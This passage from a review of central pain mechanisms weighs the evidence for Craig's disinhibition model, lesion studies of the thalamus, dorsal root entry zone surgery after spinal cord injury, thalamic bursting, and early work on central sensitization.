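| Skin at normal temperature, lateral route destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No pain |

The polymodal signal stays at 6 in the first three rows, so all the pain there comes from losing something that used to cancel that signal. Jackson thought a lesion could add a symptom in this way. The third row would explain why cool objects hurt so many patients with central pain.

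In the last row, the skin is at its normal temperature, so cold isn't driving the polymodal cells and there is nothing to release. The model therefore explains why a cool breeze hurts, but not why the pain continues in a warm bed, and about four in five of the patients studied by Barbosa and colleagues had continuous pain. Craig conjectures that the lesion also disturbs the control of blood flow. Deep tissue would then receive less blood, which would excite the polymodal cells that serve it, and those cells would cause the vessels to narrow further. In support, he notes that the painful area is often cooler than normal and that more than two-thirds of Head and Holmes's patients felt better in a warm room. If he is right, central pain depends partly on signals from the body. He called for experiments that would test the idea by warming patients' skin or the core of their bodies.

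Brain scans of healthy volunteers gave the hypothesis some support. Warm and cool stimuli on their own activated the insula and the somatosensory cortex. The grill activated these areas and the anterior cingulate cortex, as harmful heat and cold do. Craig would expect this if the illusion released activity in the medial route. But the anterior cingulate cortex is also active during itch, so the scans don't establish that its activity makes the grill hurt.

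*A Review on Various Topics on the Thermal Grill Illusion* describes a rival explanation that involves no release. In this "addition" theory, warm and cool stimuli both excite the same polymodal pathway, and the brain receives the total. One finding in its favour is that the illusion feels about as intense as the warmth and the coolness added together. If the addition theory is right, the illusion shows how two weak signals can add up to a strong one and has little to do with the effects of a stroke.

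The debate between the two theories is unresolved. *Strong and aversive cold processing and pain facilitation in fibromyalgia patients* notes that in healthy volunteers the illusion seems to depend more on the cold input than on the warm, which fits release slightly better than simple addition. It also notes that the sensation is often unpleasant without being painful. *Ineffectiveness of tactile gating shows cortical basis of nociceptive signaling* reports that touch, which can reduce pain, did not reduce the illusion, and interprets this as evidence that the illusion arises in the cortex. A cortical origin would fit Craig's view that the cooling and polymodal signals interact in the brain, but it would not identify the circuit.

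Craig suggested a more direct test using the grill on people who have central pain. It should produce the usual illusion on the healthy side of the body, but the painful side should have no inhibition left to remove, so the grill should do nothing there or hurt only as much as any cool object does. Patients could also say whether the illusion on their healthy side feels like their central pain.

### Patients who do not fit

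Researchers can test Craig's hypothesis by checking whether the lesion interrupts the lateral route. If the lesion is in the thalamus, the obvious place to look is VMpo.

*Thalamic thermo-algesic transmission* (Montes, Magnin and colleagues, 2005) describes a man with a small stroke in the left thalamus. He suddenly lost some of his sense of touch, pain and temperature on the right side of his body, and later developed central pain and allodynia there. When the researchers laid his MRI scan over an atlas of the thalamus, the lesion covered the front two-thirds of the nucleus that relays sensation from the body, and smaller parts of two neighbouring nuclei. It did not extend far enough back or down to include the supposed site of VMpo.

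Montes and colleagues also found that the response of the patient's brain to stimuli that travel in the touch pathway had fallen by 67 per cent, while its response to painful laser heat had fallen by only 33 per cent. Most of the heat signal was evidently bypassing the damaged nuclei, so they concluded that there must be an important relay for pain and temperature further back. Craig had argued for such a relay, VMpo, but it seems to have survived in this patient, who had central pain anyway. However, laser pulses test the heat-pain signal and not the cooling signal, and the man's sense of temperature was impaired. His case therefore counts more heavily against the importance of VMpo than against the idea that central pain comes from losing inhibition by cold.

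A single patient could be an exception. *Thalamic sensory strokes with and without pain* (Krause, Brunecker and colleagues, 2012) compared 18 patients who had central pain after a thalamic stroke with 12 who had lasting sensory symptoms but no pain. The lesions reached VMpo in only three of the 18 patients with pain, and only partly. In three others, the lesions missed both VMpo and the main relay for body sensation, and lay mostly in the front of the pulvinar. The main relay was damaged in both groups, but the lesions in the pain group were further back, lower and nearer the outside, where fibres of the spinothalamic tract end. Krause and colleagues concluded that VMpo is not pivotal in thalamic pain.

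This result depends on an atlas, which can only estimate where a small nucleus lies in a particular brain. A lesion might also spare VMpo but cut the fibres that run into or out of it. Still, if VMpo were decisive, we would expect more than three of the 18 patients to have damage there. The lesions fit a broader rule much better: damage where spinothalamic fibres end can cause pain, whichever nucleus they end in. Lesion maps from other studies of thalamic stroke also support this rule.

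There is some doubt about whether VMpo is a separate nucleus. Craig and his colleagues identified it by tracing fibres in monkeys, then recognised what looked like the same structure in human tissue. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* notes that some anatomists question this, and that no imaging study has confidently shown VMpo in living people.

Cold signals also reach the brain by more than one route. *Thermosensory thalamus* describes parallel streams for temperature, one of which runs through the main relay for body sensation to the somatosensory cortex. *Characterisation of cold-selective lamina I spinal projection neurons in the mouse* reports that the lamina I cells that respond only to cold appear to send fibres both to that relay and to a nucleus further back that connects with the posterior insula. The human pathway may differ from the mouse's, but if it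 is similar, a stroke could destroy one cold route while another kept supplying some inhibition. That might help explain why only some people with similar losses of sensation have pain, though nobody has tested the idea.

Even if VMpo is set aside, Craig's model does not easily explain three further observations. First, light touch hurts many patients with central pain, whereas his model concerns cold. He accepted that other cells, deeper in the dorsal horn, might cause pain from touch.

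Craig reports that opioids rarely relieve central pain, which is a second difficulty for this explanation. He also reports that morphine quiets the polymodal cells in lamina I and makes the cooling-specific cells more active. Both effects should reduce the burning, and the first should do so even in a patient whose cooling signal no longer reaches the brain. One possible reason opioids rarely help is that, in many patients, the activity behind the pain arises above the spinal cord.

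The third problem is timing. When experimenters block a nerve's A fibres, cold soon feels burning to the volunteer. If a stroke released pain in the same way, the pain should start at once. In some patients it does, but in many it takes weeks or months to appear. Craig suggests that in these cases the original lesion may grow, through further injury or degeneration, until it interrupts enough of the pathway. It seems at least as likely that the loss of inhibition starts a slower change in the surviving circuits. Craig thought such changes were secondary, because central pain can start and stop immediately. For example, a small dose of the anaesthetic propofol can relieve it within moments, though only temporarily. Propofol, which Craig's paper mislabels as a GABA blocker, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The relief is therefore also some evidence that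 the pain involves too little inhibition.

These tests support the general idea of disinhibition better than they support Craig's circuit. The nerve-block experiments show that removing one sensory signal can make another painful, and the lesion studies don't contradict that. But the lesion studies do make it unlikely that a single nucleus, or the loss of cold signals alone, is responsible for every case.

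The released circuit may extend into the spinal cord. *The role of spinal neurons targeted by corticospinal neurons* reports that destroying the main relay for body sensation on one side of a mouse's thalamus was enough to cause long-lasting oversensitivity to touch. After the lesion, harmless touch activated neurons that run from the cortex to the spinal cord, along with the cells they connect to in the deep dorsal horn. The oversensitivity needed activity in those spinal cells both to develop and to last. Damage to the thalamus therefore changed how the intact spinal cord processed touch in these mice. An explanation based only on lateral and medial routes through the thalamus leaves out these signals from the cortex to the spinal cord.

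### Inhibition from the zona incerta

More recent animal research has looked elsewhere for the lost inhibition, often in the zona incerta, a thin layer of cells beneath the thalamus. The zona incerta receives signals from the spinothalamic tract and sends inhibitory GABA fibres to the thalamus. In rodents, one of its targets is the posterior thalamic nucleus (PO), which combines signals from the spinal cord and the cortex.

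An incoming pain signal excites PO and also excites the zona incerta, which then inhibits PO. If a lesion weakens the zona incerta's input, PO may lose more inhibition than excitation. This is roughly what happens in rats with spinal cord lesions. Neurons in the zona incerta fire less than normal, both at rest and in response to stimulation of the body, while neurons in PO fire more. The PO neurons also over-respond to stimulation of the face, although the signals reaching them from the face's first relay are no stronger than before, so the extra activity doesn't come from extra input, at least for the face.

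The motor cortex can also trigger this inhibition. *Thalamic remodeling underlying below-level neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on rats whose spinothalamic tract had been destroyed on one side with an electric current. Stimulating the motor cortex excited some neurons in the zona incerta and suppressed many in PO. Silencing the zona incerta with a drug removed most of that suppression, so the motor cortex appears to inhibit PO mainly through the zona incerta.

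This would help explain why stimulating the motor cortex can relieve pain. The relief lasts only 30 to 90 minutes after the stimulation ends, according to a research profile published by CDMRP (2014), a medical research programme of the US Department of Defense. Such brief relief suggests that the stimulation temporarily replaces the missing inhibition without repairing whatever caused the loss.

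Stimulating the zona incerta directly has made rats with neuropathic pain less sensitive to painful stimuli. *Stimulation of zona incerta selectively modulates pain in humans* reports that stimulation can also alter pain in people. This is evidence that the human zona incerta can influence pain, but not that its failure causes central pain, because stimulating it could reduce pain that has another cause.

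A second candidate mechanism involves the synapses inside PO. Nerve endings that release GABA and those that release the excitatory transmitter glutamate both carry GABA-B receptors. When GABA reaches these receptors, the ending releases less of its own transmitter. Chen and colleagues describe recordings from PO slices from mice with a spinothalamic tract lesion on one side. In normal mice, GABA-B receptors continuously limit GABA release. In the injured mice, this limit was gone, and the receptors' control over glutamate release was weaker. Steady inhibition through GABA-A receptors had not changed.

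Weaker control over glutamate should make PO more active, but removing a limit on GABA release should, by itself, increase inhibition and make PO less active. The recordings can't show which effect is larger in a living animal. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet restored the receptors' function in living animals to see whether the animals' behaviour returns to normal.

The evidence for both candidates has other limits. It comes from small, deliberate lesions of one tract, whereas an accident that crushes the spinal cord damages many pathways and causes widespread inflammation. Neither experiment involved a stroke. The researchers also judged pain by how readily an animal pulled its paw away from heat or pressure. An animal may do this sooner because a reflex has become stronger, and the test can't detect the continuous burning that troubles patients most.

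Evidence from people is limited. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 12 people with complete spinal cord injuries and lasting below-level pain had less GABA in the thalamus, relative to a reference chemical, than 11 people with similar injuries and no pain. Comparing them with pain-free patients is more informative than comparing them with healthy people, because the injury itself changes the thalamus. But the method measures GABA across a whole region, so it can't show which synapses are affected, and low GABA could be a result of the pain. In a later study, seven people used a virtual-reality walking programme for 10 days. Their pain fell and their thalamic GABA rose, but larger rises in GABA were not reliably accompanied by larger falls in pain.

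Another major source of thalamic inhibition is the reticular nucleus, a thin shell of GABA neurons around the outer side of the thalamus. *Reduced GABAergic transmission in the ventrobasal thalamus contributes to thermal hyperalgesia* found that rats with chronic inflammation had less GABA than normal in the thalamus's main sensory relay, and that activating the fibres from the reticular nucleus made the rats less sensitive to painful heat. This shows that weak inhibition in the thalamus can worsen pain, but because the rats' nervous systems were undamaged, it provides little evidence about how a lesion would weaken that inhibition.

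Some researchers have proposed the opposite fault, too much inhibition. *Thalamus and neurogenic pain* (1993) reports recordings from the medial thalamus of 45 patients with pain from nerve or brain damage. Of 318 units, 316 did not respond when the researchers stimulated the body, and about half fired in short bursts. Thalamic neurons tend to fire this way after strong inhibition, so the researchers suggested that the reticular nucleus was inhibiting the thalamus too much. Excess inhibition and abnormal activity can therefore occur in the same cell, and measuring the amount of inhibition in a patient's thalamus would not be enough to tell whether it was suppressing pain or helping to cause it.

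## Pain after spinal cord injury: abnormal activity in the cord and thalamus

A stroke leaves the spinal cord intact, so signals from a painful hand can still travel towards the brain. A severe spinal cord injury can block signals from below the injury, yet some people have burning pain in legs that seem to have no working connection with the brain. The pain might arise in the brain, in the cord above the injury, or in the cord below it if signals can get around the injury. There is evidence for each possibility, and the most direct comes from surgery.

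### Pain at the injury and pain below it

Clinicians classify neuropathic pain after a spinal cord injury by where the patient feels it relative to the lowest segment of the cord that still works normally. They find that segment using dermatomes, strips of skin that each send signals to one segment. *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury* defines at-level pain as pain at that segment's dermatome or up to three dermatomes below it. If a man's cord works normally as far as the tenth thoracic segment, which serves the skin around the navel, at-level pain might feel like a burning belt around his waist, while below-level pain might be in his calves or feet.

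Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 6,318 participants, in which about 57 per cent had neuropathic pain and about 30 per cent had below-level pain. More severe injuries did not clearly cause more below-level pain. Individual studies mostly found similar rates of neuropathic pain. In *Acute injury characteristics predict chronic neuropathic pain development after spinal cord injury*, 36 of 61 patients (59 per cent) had it six and 12 months after the injury. In the vitamin D study, 96 of 182 people (53 per cent) had it, but only 36 (20 per cent) had below-level pain, so the rate of below-level pain is less certain.

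Even the lower figure is well above the 3 to 12 per cent of stroke patients who develop central pain. One likely reason is that a stroke can damage any part of the brain and most strokes miss the pain pathway, whereas a serious injury to the narrow spinal cord usually damages it.

The pain tends to start late, as it does after a stroke. In the vitamin D study, it began more than three months after the injury in 85 of the 96 people who had it.

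### Severe pain in legs that feel nothing

Falci, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropathic pain relief and altered brain networks after dorsal root entry zone*, describe eight people with severe pain of this kind. All had clinically complete injuries, meaning an examination found no sensation or voluntary movement in the lowest segments of the cord. They had continuous pain below the injury, with surges several times a day, in areas where they felt nothing when tested. In interviews, six of them rated their worst daily pain at 10 out of 10, where 10 meant pain that brought them close to suicide. Antidepressants, antiseizure drugs and opioids had not helped enough.

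*Phantom body pain in paraplegics* (1978), by the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurosurgeon John Loeser, describes patients who still had severe pain after surgeons had cut completely through the spinal cord or removed a segment of it. Blocking the sympathetic nerves on both sides of the body didn't stop the pain either. Melzack and Loeser concluded that signals from the legs could no longer reach the brain, so the brain itself must be generating the pattern of activity that causes the pain.

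Melzack (1990), in *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix*, expanded this into a general theory. People with a complete break in the cord often say they can still feel their legs, sometimes in the wrong place. One man, thrown from his motorcycle and paralysed, felt for up to 15 hours that he was still sitting on it, although he could see his legs stretched out. Others feel cramp in particular muscles. Melzack proposed that a widespread network in the brain, which he called the neuromatrix, produces the whole experience of having a body. Genes lay down the network, and signals from the body then shape and trigger it. When those signals stop, he suggested, the network produces an abnormal pattern that the person feels as burning.

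This is a good argument that the brain organises the experience, because a few misfiring cells in the cord couldn't supply the detail of a leg that feels bent, heavy and cramped. But it doesn't show that the brain keeps the pain going by itself. Melzack accepted that cord cells above a break become overactive when they lose their input. Removing a segment of cord leaves those cells in place and connected to the brain, so the 1978 cases can't rule them out as the pain generator, the site whose abnormal activity keeps the pain going.

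### Destroying overactive cells in the cord

Falci and colleagues looked for the generator in the dorsal root entry zone, the strip along the back of the cord where the sensory nerve roots enter. The outer layers of the dorsal horn lie just beneath it. The surgeons inserted an electrode at many points in the zone, above and below the injury, and recorded for one second at each. They judged a spot overactive if its signals were stronger and faster than usual and included at least three short bursts at 65 to 100 hertz. They then burned the overactive spots with brief pulses of current and recorded from them again.

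About 12 days after the operation, all eight patients had almost complete relief. Five of the six patients treated at every overactive site still had complete or nearly complete relief a year later, and the sixth had about half. The other two had refused treatment above the injury because they feared losing arm function. Their pain returned in full within two months.

If treatment above the injury made no difference and two of the eight patients relapsed at random, the chance that it would be these two is 1 in 28, because eight patients form 28 possible pairs. This suggests that cells above the injury matter. But the patients chose their own treatment, and one of the two who relapsed also developed an unstable spine that narrowed the canal around the cord, which could have brought the pain back. Nobody had a sham operation for comparison, because Falci and colleagues thought that one lasting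 hours would be hard to justify in such vulnerable people. A placebo response could explain some of the early relief, but it is less likely to explain a year of relief in people whom several drugs had failed.

The operation caused all six patients treated above the injury to lose sensation up to the highest treated segment. One developed a patch of pain about the size of a large coin at the new border of numbness, and rated it 8 out of 10. Destroying dorsal horn cells may have caused this new central pain while removing the original one.

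Recording from the cord first seems to help. *Dorsal root entry zone microcoagulation for spinal cord injury—related central pain*, an earlier paper from Falci's team, reports that surgeons who operated without recordings had obtained fair to good relief in about half of patients. SCIRE Project's *Dorsal Root Entry Zone Procedure Post SCI Pain* (2023) reports that seven of the first nine patients the team treated with recordings had at least 50 per cent relief, and five of those had complete relief. These samples are small, and the patients treated without recordings had different surgeons.

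Sitthinamsuwan, Ounahachok and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative outcomes of microsurgical dorsal root entry zone lesioning (DREZotomy) for intractable pain*, report much less encouraging results. They operated on the segments that matched the painful dermatomes, plus one segment above and one below, without looking for overactive cells. The table gives pain scores out of 10 for their four patients with diffuse pain below a spinal cord injury. In the segment names, T means thoracic, L lumbar and S sacral, and the numbers run from the top down.

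| Patient | Segments destroyed | Before surgery | After one year | At last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T11–S3 on the right, L3–S3 on the left | 10 | 1 | 8 (89 months) |
| 2 | T9–S3 | 9 | 6 | 7 (32 months) |
| 3 | T7–S3 | 10 | 6 | 6 (23 months) |
| 4 | T12–S3 | 9 | 2 | 10 (17 months) |

Two other patients with spinal cord injuries had pain only in a band near the injury. They did better, with pain scores falling from 10 to 2 and from 10 to 4 by their last follow-up. Sitthinamsuwan and colleagues conclude that people with diffuse below-level pain are poor candidates for the operation.

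Surgeons who chose where to operate by dermatome might have missed the overactive cells in patients 1 and 4, as Falci's team could argue. That is harder to believe of patients 2 and 3, because their surgeons destroyed the entire stretch from T9 to S2, which includes all the overactive sites that Falci and colleagues list. These two patients also had the least relief after a year. Perhaps their overactive cells were higher up, or perhaps by then the brain could sustain their pain without the cord. Early relief is also not necessarily a cure, since patient 1 did well for three years before the pain came back.

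### How signals might get past the injury

If cells below a complete injury generate pain, their signals need a route around the injury to reach the brain. Falci and colleagues propose the sympathetic nervous system, which controls blood vessels, sweating and the internal organs. Its nerves leave the cord and join a chain of nerve clusters alongside the spine. Signals could in principle leave the cord below the injury, travel up this chain and re-enter the cord above the injury.

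Their best evidence comes from three patients described in *Spinal cord injury below-level neuropathic pain relief with dorsal root entry zone* (2018). In all three, the injury had completely severed the cord, and surgery above the gap had failed to relieve the pain. Surgeons then destroyed overactive zones below the gap only, and all three had complete or nearly complete relief over follow-up periods of 1.5 to 11 years.

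In the 2024 study, by contrast, the two patients treated only below the injury relapsed. Some of the three patients who had a second operation had already had overactive zones above the gap destroyed in their earlier, unsuccessful operations, so the second may have worked by completing the treatment. This can't explain every case, because the others had previously had only a cyst drained.

Falci and colleagues also point to a mismatch between where the cells are and where the pain is. One patient in the 2024 study rated the pain in the thighs, calves, feet and rectal area at 10. The surgeons found overactivity only from T9 to T11, which normally serve a band of skin around the trunk. After they treated those segments, the pain disappeared everywhere except in the feet, where it fell by 70 per cent. Falci and colleagues say such patterns match the regions that the sympathetic nerves from those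 segments supply.

The route remains speculative. Nobody has traced the fibres that would carry the pain, and the sympathetic blocks in the 1978 cases did not stop it. Falci and colleagues answer that a temporary block may be incomplete and would miss any sympathetic fibres that ascend within the cord. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. They add that brain scans showed no change in the thalamus's connections after surgery, and they take this as a sign that the pain had bypassed the spinothalamic tract. The scans covered only eight patients, so they could easily have missed a change.

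A less exotic possibility is that some fibres survive within the cord, since an injury can be clinically complete without a physical gap. Researchers call an injury "discomplete" if it looks complete on examination but some fibres still conduct. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 11 people with long-standing complete injuries. In six, touching or hurting a numb area activated the matching part of the somatosensory cortex, even though they could not report the stimulus. Surviving fibres may explain why a skin sore or a bladder infection worsened the pain of Falci's patients, although sympathetic fibres would explain that too.

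Surviving fibres also seem to be associated with pain. In people scanned soon after an injury, the width of the tissue spared at the front of the cord correlated with whether they later had neuropathic pain. In another study, people with more intense pain had kept more of their sense of warmth, cold and vibration below the injury. But the fibres don't determine who has pain. When researchers tested the spinothalamic pathway with pulses of heat, the brain's response was abnormal in 94 per cent of patients with below-level pain and in 71 per cent of those without neuropathic pain, a difference that could be due to chance.

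Falci and colleagues reject surviving fibres as a cause of below-level pain because removing a segment of cord, which would destroy those fibres, does not relieve it. They cite only the 1978 paper for this, and it described a handful of patients. Those cases show that some people can have the pain without any fibres crossing the injury, but other people's pain may still depend on such fibres.

Most of these results are therefore compatible. Overactive cells above an injury could send signals to the brain through normal pathways, even after surgeons remove a segment further down. In a discomplete injury, surviving fibres could carry abnormal signals from below. In both cases the brain would turn those signals into the feeling of a burning leg, as Melzack thought. The hardest results to explain come from the very few patients with a severed cord whose pain stopped after treatment below the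 gap. The generator is unlikely to be the same in every patient. Chen and colleagues mention a later study of 24 patients in which brain structure and connections before dorsal root surgery differed between those who later did well and those who did badly.

### From lost input to bursts of firing

The thalamus is one place where pain that began in the cord could become partly independent of it. Chen and colleagues bruised the spinal cords of rats, and four weeks later neurons in the main sensory relay of the thalamus were firing too much. They then cut the cord completely, just above the injury, and reported that some of the abnormal firing continued. That firing therefore no longer depended entirely on signals from the damaged cord.

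A thalamic neuron can become more disruptive after losing its input. The usual explanation involves T-type calcium channels, pores in the neuron's membrane that let calcium in. The voltages below are approximate.

1. The injury destroys spinothalamic fibres, which normally excite thalamic neurons by releasing glutamate.
2. With less excitation, the voltage inside the neuron drops from about −60 millivolts to −70 or lower. This is called hyperpolarization, and extra inhibition from the reticular nucleus could add to it.
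3. At −60 millivolts most T-type channels are in an inactive state and can't open. After about a tenth of a second at the lower voltage, they recover.
4. A small excitation now opens many of them at once. Calcium flows in and raises the voltage for a few hundredths of a second, during which the neuron fires a rapid burst of electrical spikes.
5. The raised voltage makes the channels inactive again. The neuron falls silent, its voltage drops, and the cycle can repeat several times a second.

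A thalamic neuron at its usual voltage fires faster when its input is stronger, so its output carries information about the stimulus. In burst mode, a weak input can trigger the same burst as a strong one. The cortex could then receive strong, repeated signals from the part of the thalamus that represents the legs, even when nothing is stimulating the legs. Healthy thalamic neurons also burst during sleep, so bursting alone is not a sign of disease.

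Some evidence from rats suggests that T-type channels contribute to pain. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers damaged the spinothalamic tract on one side and examined slices of the thalamus two weeks later. Groups of neurons in the main sensory relay fired in bursts more than normal. Ethosuximide, an epilepsy drug that blocks T-type channels, suppressed the bursts in the slices and reduced oversensitivity to touch and heat in living rats. However, the living rats received the drug throughout the body, and T-type channels exist in many other places, including the dorsal horn, so the drug may have helped by acting outside the thalamus.

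### Recordings from patients' brains

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake while placing an electrode in the thalamus. This lets them record from single neurons and ask what the patient feels when they stimulate a spot. *Human Thalamic Somatosensory Nucleus (Ventral Caudal, Vc) as a Locus for Stimulation* (Chien, Korzeniewska and colleagues, 2017) reviews such work from Frederick Lenz's laboratory. In the main sensory relay, currents of 20 to 30 millionths of an ampere affect a region about a third of a millimetre across. Stimulating such a spot can cause a feeling in one small part of the body, such as part of a finger.

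In people who have lost a limb, or lost feeling in part of the body through another major injury, stimulating the corresponding part of the thalamus often still causes a sensation in the missing or numb part. In some of those who also have lasting pain, the stimulation hurts. This helps to explain how a person can have pain in a numb leg. The thalamic cells that represent the leg are still present, and anything that activates them can produce a feeling in the leg, even if stimulating the skin does not.

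Lenz's group also varied the frequency of the electrical pulses and the number in each burst. At some sites, the patient felt pain whatever the pattern. At others, the intensity of the feeling and the patient's description of it changed as the frequency or number of pulses increased. Artificial bursts in the human thalamus can therefore cause pain, but other patterns can too.

The 1993 recordings of bursting cells in the medial thalamus provide the most direct link between natural bursts and pain. After making the recordings, the surgeons destroyed a small part of this region, a procedure called medial thalamotomy. Of the 45 patients, 67 per cent had at least 50 per cent pain relief, without losing bodily sensation. The most effective lesions were in the central lateral nucleus, where the surgeons had also found bursting cells.

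This is suggestive, but destroying a nucleus removes all its activity, so we can't tell from the relief whether the bursts were the harmful part. There was also no sham operation, and the patients' pain came from several kinds of nerve and brain damage, so the 67 per cent figure is not a success rate for spinal cord injury. More recently, a small trial used focused ultrasound to destroy the same nucleus without opening the skull. Patients reported less pain and better daily function, but Chen and colleagues note that this trial also had no control group and included several causes of pain.

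### Thalamocortical dysrhythmia

In 1999 the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás and his colleagues based a broader theory, thalamocortical dysrhythmia, on bursting. The thalamus and cortex excite each other in loops, so if a group of thalamic neurons bursts four to eight times a second, the connected patch of cortex may fall into the same slow rhythm, called theta. That patch then inhibits its neighbours less than it should. According to the theory, cells around its edge start to fire very fast, and this produces the pain.

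The theory connects events inside single neurons to activity that scalp electrodes can measure, and it explains how losing a signal could create a sensation. It predicts that people with central pain have more slow activity in the brain than people with the same injury and no pain.

Studies of spinal cord injury give mixed results on this point. Chen and colleagues describe one in which the strongest rhythm between 6 and 12 hertz was slower in patients with pain, even after the researchers allowed for differences in lost sensation. But in another study, people with numbness and pain had less theta activity than people with numbness alone, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A third found that changes in theta connections were stronger in people with pain, while changes in the faster rhythms, which the theory treats as the direct source of the pain, were similar in people with and without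 pain.

The timing of the unusual brain rhythms better supports the idea that they contribute to pain. Some patients had these rhythms before their pain began, and a computer model could use them to predict, to some extent, who would develop pain in the next six months. If the rhythms come first, they can't just be a response to pain, although the injury might still cause both. However, models that identify pain from these rhythms do not transfer well to new data. In one case, accuracy fell from above 80 per cent within single datasets to 66.6 per cent on independent ones.

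Critics also object that the theory explains too much. Llinás and his colleagues applied it to tinnitus, Parkinson's disease and depression as well as pain, and surgeons find similar bursts in patients with movement disorders. If the same rhythm occurs with ringing in the ears, a tremor or a burning foot, it can't by itself determine which one the person has. Its location might, but scalp recordings are too coarse to show which thalamic nucleus is involved.

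Evidence from rats raises the same difficulty. A week after a spinal cord injury, more neurons than usual fired rhythmically in the rats' main sensory relay, whether or not the animals had become oversensitive to touch. Exaggerated responses to stimulation and firing that outlasted the stimulus occurred mainly in the oversensitive animals. The rhythmic firing may be a general effect of the injury, while the exaggerated responses may be more closely connected to pain.

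### Sodium channels and inflammation in the thalamus

Sodium channels change as well as calcium channels. Four weeks after a spinal cord injury, neurons in rats' main sensory relay made more of a sodium channel called Nav1.3, which can help a neuron fire repeatedly. These were the same rats whose neurons kept firing abnormally after researchers cut the cord. The neurons fired more at rest, responded too strongly to both harmless and painful stimuli, kept firing after the stimuli ended, and responded to larger areas of the body than normal.

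To test whether the channel was responsible, the researchers used antisense DNA, short strands that stop cells from making a particular protein. The treatment lowered Nav1.3 in the thalamus and reduced the abnormal firing. But they injected it into the fluid around the lower spinal cord, so it may have affected the thalamus indirectly, by reducing abnormal activity in the cord. Chen and colleagues also report that each burst was shorter and contained fewer spikes after the injury than normal, and that the antisense treatment partly reversed this. Simply counting bursts could therefore miss a change in how they are organised.

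Immune cells in the thalamus also react to a spinal cord injury. Microglia, the immune cells of the brain and cord, can release substances that make neurons more excitable. Injured or overactive neurons can activate microglia by releasing a signalling protein called CCL21. In rats with a bruised cord, microglia in the thalamus's main sensory relay began to change after about two weeks and changed further by four weeks, as the animals became more sensitive to touch. This slow course resembles the delay before many patients develop pain.

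One group of researchers tested this chain of events in several ways. Stimulating the spinothalamic region of the cord in uninjured rats raised CCL21 in the thalamus. In injured rats, blocking and then cutting the cord lowered CCL21 in the thalamus. Injecting CCL21 into the thalamus of uninjured rats briefly activated their microglia and made the animals pull their paws away sooner. When the researchers injected an antibody that neutralises CCL21 into the thalamus of injured rats, the microglia became less reactive, the neurons responded less to brushing, pressing and pinching, and the animals became less sensitive.

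This is stronger evidence than the Nav1.3 experiment because the researchers acted on the thalamus itself. It shows that signals from the cord can change how the thalamus responds, and that reversing one of those changes can reduce oversensitivity. Nobody has shown that the CCL21 travels to the thalamus from the injury, though, and the neurons may release it locally when the cord excites them. A more recent study in mice found no increase in microglia in the thalamus, although some showed chemical signs of activation.

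The antibody reduced the neurons' responses to stimulation but did not significantly change how much they fired at rest. If firing at rest causes continuous burning, blocking CCL21 might make a patient's skin less sensitive without relieving the burning. Paw-withdrawal tests could not have revealed this, and Chen and colleagues warn against equating their results with patients' spontaneous pain.

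The same warning applies to an otherwise persuasive experiment on mice with spinal cord injuries. When researchers labelled and then silenced the neurons in the lateral thalamus that responded to light touch, the mice became less sensitive to touch and their cortex responded less to it. After the injury, neurons that run from the cortex to the spinal cord had also grown more branches into the thalamus. Silencing these neurons reduced the mice's sensitivity to touch even after it was well established. At least in these mice, the brain was helping to amplify touch signals from below the injury. It is not known whether the mice were in pain when nothing touched them.

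### What scans of patients can add

People can report spontaneous pain, but researchers can't silence selected cells in their brains, so most human studies compare scans instead. A meta-analysis of 20 studies found that 410 people with spinal cord injuries had less grey matter in the thalamus than 406 healthy people. It did not separate those with pain from those without, so the loss could come from missing sensation or years of paralysis rather than from pain.

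Other studies have compared injured patients with and without pain. In one small study, seven people with paraplegia and neuropathic pain had lower levels of a chemical marker of healthy neurons in the thalamus than nine people with paraplegia and no pain, and those with the worst pain had the lowest levels. In a study of 30 patients, shrinkage related to the injury was mainly in the medial thalamus, while tissue differences related to pain were mainly in the lateral thalamus, which contains the main sensory relay.

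Even these results are correlations, and severe pain or the drugs taken for it might also lower the marker. Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in the thalamus probably help link abnormal signals from the cord to the brain's wider pain networks, but are neither the only cause of below-level pain nor sufficient to produce it.

If pain after spinal cord injury came from a general failure of the brain's signals that restrain pain, patients should be worse at suppressing one pain when they feel another. Two small studies tested this on parts of the body above the injury and found no overall difference between patients with pain and healthy people. Among the patients, one study linked worse pain to weaker suppression, and the other linked it to stronger suppression.

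## Central sensitization: how pain circuits become too responsive

Strokes and spinal cord injuries destroy part of the pain pathway, but pain can also become stronger when the brain and spinal cord are intact. After a burn on the hand, for example, the undamaged skin around the burn may start to hurt when a sleeve brushes against it. Researchers call this tenderness secondary hyperalgesia.

Researchers disagreed for decades about the cause of this tenderness. *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity* recounts that Thomas Lewis, who studied it systematically, thought it arose in the skin. He proposed that signals from the wound travelled back out along branches of the same nerves and released substances that excited neighbouring nerves. Hardy and colleagues thought instead that the barrage of signals from the wound left a pool of neurons in the spinal cord in an excited state. In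 the early 1980s most researchers still thought the cause was in the skin, with good reason, since experiments in the 1970s had found that nociceptors in injured skin become more sensitive, especially to heat.

### Woolf's experiment

The neuroscientist Clifford Woolf studied the reflex that pulls a rat's paw away from harm. In *Evidence for a central component of post-injury pain hypersensitivity* (1983), he concluded that injury strengthens this reflex partly by changing the spinal cord itself.

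*Central Sensitization* (Latremoliere and Woolf, 2009) describes how Woolf recorded from single motor neurons that supply a hamstring muscle in rats. These neurons were normally silent, and fired only when he pinched or heated a rat's toes or paw intensely enough to threaten damage. He then heated the paw repeatedly until it was mildly inflamed. For several hours afterwards, the neurons fired more easily, responded to stimuli over a larger area of skin, and could fire in response to even a light touch.

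This could still have been an effect of sensitive skin, so Woolf made three checks. He stimulated touch fibres electrically, and they now made the motor neurons fire, which they had not done before the burn. He numbed the injured area with local anaesthetic, and the enlarged area of sensitivity did not shrink. He also replaced the burn with 20 seconds of slow electrical pulses to a nerve, strong enough to activate its C fibres. This produced a similar change, which lasted tens of minutes.

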